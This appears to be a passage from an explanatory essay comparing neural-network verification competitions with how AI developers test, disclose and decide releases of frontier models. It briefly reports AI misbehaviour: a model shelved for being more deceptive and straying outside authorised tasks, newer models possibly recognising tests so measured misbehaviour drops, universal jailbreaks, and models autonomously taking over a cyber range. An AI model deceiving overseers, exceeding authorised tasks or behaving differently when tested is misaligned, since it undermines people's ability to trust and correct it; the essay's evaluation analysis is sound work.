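The organisers listed benchmarks for tracking progress as an idea, in the same words, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The reports don't explain the delay. One difficulty is that the regular track depends on a vote, so entrants could drop the benchmark once it became inconvenient. A fixed benchmark also gives teams several years to tune their tools for it. A good one has to last longer than the old CIFAR benchmark did.

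Rerunning an old tool would avoid some of these difficulties, but it has a flaw that Brix and colleagues describe, which is that the old tool has not been tuned for the new problems. If the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN were run on the 2026 problems, the comparison would therefore overstate progress. Running the new version on the 2025 problems as well would show how large the bias is, provided its team had not kept the settings tuned for those problems.

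### What system cards disclose

When an AI company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's testing and safeguards. The best cards are long and contain results that embarrass the developer. But the developer decides what to include, and outsiders can rarely rerun the tests.

Developers even choose when to report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but a summary can still leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the test.

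*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was close to its threshold for high biological risk but had not crossed it. The published results included tests on which o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it didn't explain what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. In VNN-COMP, by contrast, the rules set the score for each answer in advance.

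Two wider audits suggest that good disclosure is uncommon:

- *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use. The average was 40, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.
- *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents. For 25 of them the developer had published no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

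The average in the transparency index had fallen from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two averages, like VNN-COMP's scores, are not directly comparable. Disclosure may well have become worse, but the averages don't show by how much.

A reporting standard could make the cards easier to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, drawing on advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. The list includes an example question, the version of the model tested, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and how human experts did on the same test. It also includes what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

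Suppose a model card reports only that a model scored 55% on a biology test and that experts scored 60%. If the test has 40 questions, the 95% interval for the model runs from about 40% to 70%, so the model may be clearly better than the experts. If the developer tested an early version with little elicitation, the released model may be better still. A reader who knows the number of questions, the version and the method can account for both possibilities.

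A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still report a useless test. But the need for secrecy is a weak excuse for ignoring it. Evaluators have to withhold most of the questions in a biological weapons test, but they can still report the number of questions and attempts, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Two ways to track capabilities

AI tests change even faster than verification benchmarks, and researchers have found ways to measure progress despite this. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

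*S(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).*

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Take two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. On the older benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B about 2 units above A. On a newer, harder benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C about 2 units above B and so about 4 units above A. C would score about 98% on the older benchmark, where it would be hard to tell apart from an even better model.

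Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The score has no meaning outside the scale, so a reader can't learn from it what a model with 174 points can do. Capability is also reduced to one quantity, and a developer that concentrates on the benchmarks in the index can raise its score without an equal improvement elsewhere.

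METR's time horizon is easy to understand because it is measured in minutes and hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. They fitted a similar curve, using the time a person needs as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. If a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 12 minutes, the curve predicts that it will succeed on about 23% of four-hour tasks.

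Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of other models, which is cheap and works for any benchmark. METR measures it by how long people take, which makes the result easier to interpret but is slow and expensive. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any hour of a person's work, since real jobs are often less well defined than test tasks.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

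The method has limits. If the horizon kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 270 hours in a year, and METR would have to pay people to work for nearly seven weeks on a single task to find out how long it takes. Tasks that long also tend to have results that a program can't check. METR also reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but somebody has to judge those results, and two careful judges may disagree. Once a model does better work than the people in the comparison, the time they took is no longer a good measure of the task's difficulty.

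### No comparable series for safety

Nothing like these two series exists for safety. The closest is a comparison in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get models to answer questions about biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Like METR's horizon, this result is in units of human effort, and it is good evidence that some safeguards improved. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

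The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that grades companies on their policies and practices. A company could therefore earn a better grade even if its newest model behaved worse.

Epoch's method would probably not work for safety benchmarks, because it needs one underlying quantity that most of the scores reflect. Capability benchmarks largely meet this condition, but Ren and colleagues found that some safety scores rise with capability and others fall. A safety index would therefore depend mainly on which benchmarks its creators included. If they included mostly those whose scores rise with capability, the index would measure capability even though it was called a safety index.

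It would make more sense to keep a separate series for each question, such as how well models resist jailbreaks or how often they commit sabotage in simulated research work. Even these would be harder to maintain than a capability series. An ACAS Xu property that held in 2021 still holds in 2026, but a model that resisted every known attack in January may fail in June because somebody has published a better attack. Behaviour tests have the opposite bias, since measured misbehaviour can drop just because newer models recognise more of the tests.

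For jailbreaks, evaluators could separate changes in safeguards from changes in attacks by testing old models with new attacks. Suppose red teams broke last year's model in 20% of attempts last year, and today they break it in 50% of attempts and the new model in 30%. The new safeguards are better, but attackers have improved even more, so a chart of the original results would show the attack success rate rising from 20% to 30%. The comparison requires access to last year's model with its original safeguards. Outsiders can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but only the developer can provide access to a closed one.

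## What the results have been used to decide

VNN-COMP results mainly help people decide which verifier to use. A proof could also help a regulator decide whether an aircraft may carry a particular network. ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for judging how close the field is to that use, because it grew out of a real collision-avoidance system. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the software also formulated the properties to be verified.

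### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of systems, which chooses its advice using a table that scores every manoeuvre in every situation. The raw table fills hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a horizontal table cut down by a factor of about 180 needs more than 2 GB, but a current flight computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. The benchmark has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time left before the planes lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons.

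VNN-COMP checks four properties on all 45 networks and another six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all of them, and each reported 139 proofs and 47 violations.

Most of the 47 violations in the collision-avoidance system aren't dangerous. The running times that Ladner and colleagues list for each instance show that 39 are violations of the second property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other plane is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property orders an unnecessary turn.

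The third property is more serious. It forbids advising "clear of conflict" when the other plane is straight ahead and approaching, and three networks violate it. But those three handle cases in which the previous advice was also "clear of conflict" and the planes will stay vertically separated for at least a minute, so the advice may be sensible. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced the benchmark in *Reluplex*, left these three networks out when they tested the property. VNN-COMP includes them, following later work by the same researchers. So a valid counterexample may show only that somebody applied a property too widely.

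Each proof also covers only a limited region of inputs and establishes one fact about the network's scores there, so a network can pass and still differ from the table. According to Christensen and colleagues, formal verifiers have given strong guarantees for selected properties but not for full agreement with the table. The deployed copy of a network may also round numbers differently from the copy the verifier analysed.

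The proofs also do not cover a series of advisories. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the whole control loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice immediately and an intruder that flies straight. In one trace, the networks advise right turns while the distance to the intruder shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 in eleven seconds. The finding concerns an early prototype, not a system in service, and is compatible with the 139 proofs.

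A design called a Safety Net makes use of a verifier's failures. Christensen and colleagues describe the original version, in which researchers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advice matched the table, first with a fast incomplete method and then with slower solvers. Wherever they had no proof, they stored the table's own entries, which the aircraft checks before using the network. An "unknown" result therefore takes up memory but does not make the system less safe.

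Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for two simplified systems. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the points. This approach is simpler than verification and covers far more situations, but its guarantee holds only at the grid points, while the box method also covers the inputs between them.

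### Two closed-loop problems

All four AINNCS tools proved the cruise-control property in 2026, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. But the fastest, immrax from Georgia Tech, solved a slightly different problem. The benchmark's network acts every tenth of a second, whereas immrax models it as acting continuously. On the single-pendulum benchmark, the same assumption led immrax to find a violation of a property that the other three tools proved. An engineer has to know which version the real machine resembles before using either result.

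VerticalCAS, the nine-network, two-aircraft problem, shows how much a verdict can depend on how the problem is written. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical gap must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The tools checked four rates of descent, with a pilot who always picks either the middle acceleration the advice allows or the one that brings the planes closer. The results are from the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues.

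| Rate of descent at the start | Middle acceleration (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach) | Worst acceleration (CORA, CROWN-Reach) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

No network could have passed the last two rows. The strongest climb in the benchmark accelerates the aircraft upwards at a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, sinking at 25.5 feet per second, and begins that climb at once, the gap is 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which breaks the rule. If the aircraft sinks at 22.5 feet per second, the advice matters, because an immediate order for the strongest climb would have kept the gap above 105 feet.

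The planes start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally and still have 15 seconds left when the check ends, so a violation here isn't a near collision either. The proofs cover only those two fixed habits of the pilot, not every choice the pilot could make. Someone who read only "proved" or "violated" would learn very little about the aircraft's safety.

### Thin adoption in aviation

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a joint report on whether formal methods could help a company show that a trained network meets the agency's objectives. The report used the same application as Collins RUL, the VNN-COMP benchmark on estimating the remaining life of aircraft components.

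That benchmark tests properties an engineer might care about. One kind of property limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 sensor readings are off by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading shifts. In 2026, seven tools settled every instance. A second Collins benchmark has six instances and a network with 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found a counterexample for all six, so the competition produced no proof at that size.

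It is hard to find a public example of a regulator approving an aircraft system based on such a proof. Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have made machine learning fit the existing process up to level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. Higher levels need rules written for AI. EASA and its American counterpart have issued initial guidance, and an industry standard, AS6983, is still being developed.

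EASA's guidance leaves room for verification. The agency asks for evidence that a network is stable across its whole intended range of use, and Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can provide that. But it also asks for limits on how badly the network may perform on new data, and for a development process that an inspector can follow. Developers retrain and adjust neural networks repeatedly, which fits poorly with standards that call for a document at the end of each stage.

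*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives a different reason for slow adoption, arguing that verification is NP-complete and therefore becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. This is too pessimistic, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, whose first layer alone has millions of neurons. The paper's stronger point is that these methods need full access to a network's weights, which a supplier may not want to share.

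*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a June 2024 workshop, also notes that academics know techniques for some of the field's problems that engineers don't regularly use. In one case study, the developers of an underwater robot that follows pipes verified parts of its control loop and the networks that interpret its sonar images, and combined this with simulation and with monitoring during the mission. In another, on a robotic arm for collecting space debris, some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. A proof about a model of the arm would also have depended on how well the model captured those limits.

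### From small networks to language models

AINNCS controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. Most companies don't disclose the size of their frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as the largest VNN-COMP network.

The transformer architecture used in language models is also an obstacle. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the properties unsolved in VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark, even though its two image transformers have only two or three layers. Each pixel could change by only 1/255, and the benchmark's proposers had already replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify.

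Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried something more modest on a larger model. They asked whether a single attention head keeps doing the same job when its input changes slightly. Their method relies on the fact that a head's weights always add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has found these limits for three words:

- The first word's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7.
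- The second word's weight is between 0.3 and 0.5.
- The third word's weight is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The first word always gets the most weight, even though the limits taken separately allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. The first has at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had labelled two attention heads in its first layer as detectors of repeated words. One head gave the most weight to the earlier copy of a name in all 60 test sentences, and the other did so in 36. Zhang and colleagues then let every number in the input change by up to 0.0005. They could certify that the first head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could do so for the second head in only one. This is useful to people who study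 how models work, because the two heads had received the same label.

This is a very small step for safety. The researchers calculate that even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certified region contains no sentence except the original. Results for the whole model are weaker still, because they depend partly on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled as a precaution. No attack found a counterexample in 450 checks, but this does not prove that none exists. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. The reported matrix sizes imply that those samples were only eight tokens long.

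### Release decisions without proofs

Verifiers lag behind the models AI companies build, so the companies base release decisions on evaluations. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

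A framework has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It applied the stricter protections anyway, explaining in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. In VNN-COMP terms, it treated "unknown" as "violated". This is the cautious choice, but it also lets a company avoid building a test that could settle the question.

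Some developers and governments want companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used them for decades. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Whoever writes the case has to list the ways the model could cause such harm, choose test tasks that are no harder than the real attacks, and show that the model fails them even when testers have worked to bring out its full ability.

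A proof about ACAS Xu would fit into the same kind of argument. The claim that the aircraft avoids collisions depends on at least four things: the original table gives good advice, the network agrees with it, the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, and sensors and pilots behave as assumed. If each is 95% certain and they are independent, the whole claim is about 81% certain. A perfect proof that the network agrees with the table would raise that to only 86%. Verification is therefore most useful where the rest of the argument is already strong, as it often is in aviation, and less useful for a language model, where almost every step is uncertain.

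An evaluation that finds bad behaviour can justify stopping a release without proving a universal statement about the model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

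The harder decision came in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A better result on the same tests could mean the company had fixed the problem, or that the newer model recognised the tests more often. Outsiders would need the tests, or at least the results for both models, to judge for themselves.

### A test that went wrong and still counted

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Both models took over this one without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to succeed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

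The institute also disclosed that a mistake in its setup had given the models more initial access than it intended. The test therefore shows that the models can take over such a network from that starting point, but not that they could have reached it from outside. It also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do, because nobody was defending the network and the models' safeguards were off. But one success is enough for a capability evaluation, and the institute concluded that, despite these limits, the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models.

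An error in the other direction would have been worse. If a faulty setup had blocked a route into the network, the models might have failed, and a developer could have cited that failure in a safety case as evidence that they were harmless. Such a safety case can also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the range, which a developer could have cited as reassurance, but its successors succeeded every time.

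### What higher stakes do to incentives

The institute had good reasons to admit its mistake. It sells no models, and its reputation depends on careful testing. It also agreed with OpenAI, which had already rated the models as "Critical", so neither side had much to gain from disputing the setup. If the institute had found a dangerous capability that OpenAI denied, OpenAI's first objection would have been the extra access. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would accept an outside verdict that it disliked.

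Teams in VNN-COMP lose little by admitting a failure. Agate's developer explained the tool's bug in the competition report, and the worst consequence was last place. A company whose evaluation goes badly may lose months of sales, and publishing the result shows competitors and critics where its model is weak. Companies therefore have reasons to set thresholds that are hard to cross, word them loosely, or argue afterwards that a worrying test didn't count. Little prevents them from doing so, because they write their own frameworks and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

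High stakes also make tests harder to share. Once a cyber range influences whether a model is released, its details become valuable to any developer who wants a particular result, and publishing them would put the solution into the training data of later models. VNN-COMP can publish everything and generate new instances the next year, but building another hardened company network takes far more work.

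Secrecy isn't always necessary. Christensen and colleagues found that the earlier Safety Net studies hadn't released what others needed to repeat them, so they published the first open implementation. Their systems are simplified prototypes, which may have made publishing easier.

Aviation has dealt with part of the incentive problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly and the violation involved no crime or accident. AI developers have no comparable protection when they publish a failed evaluation.
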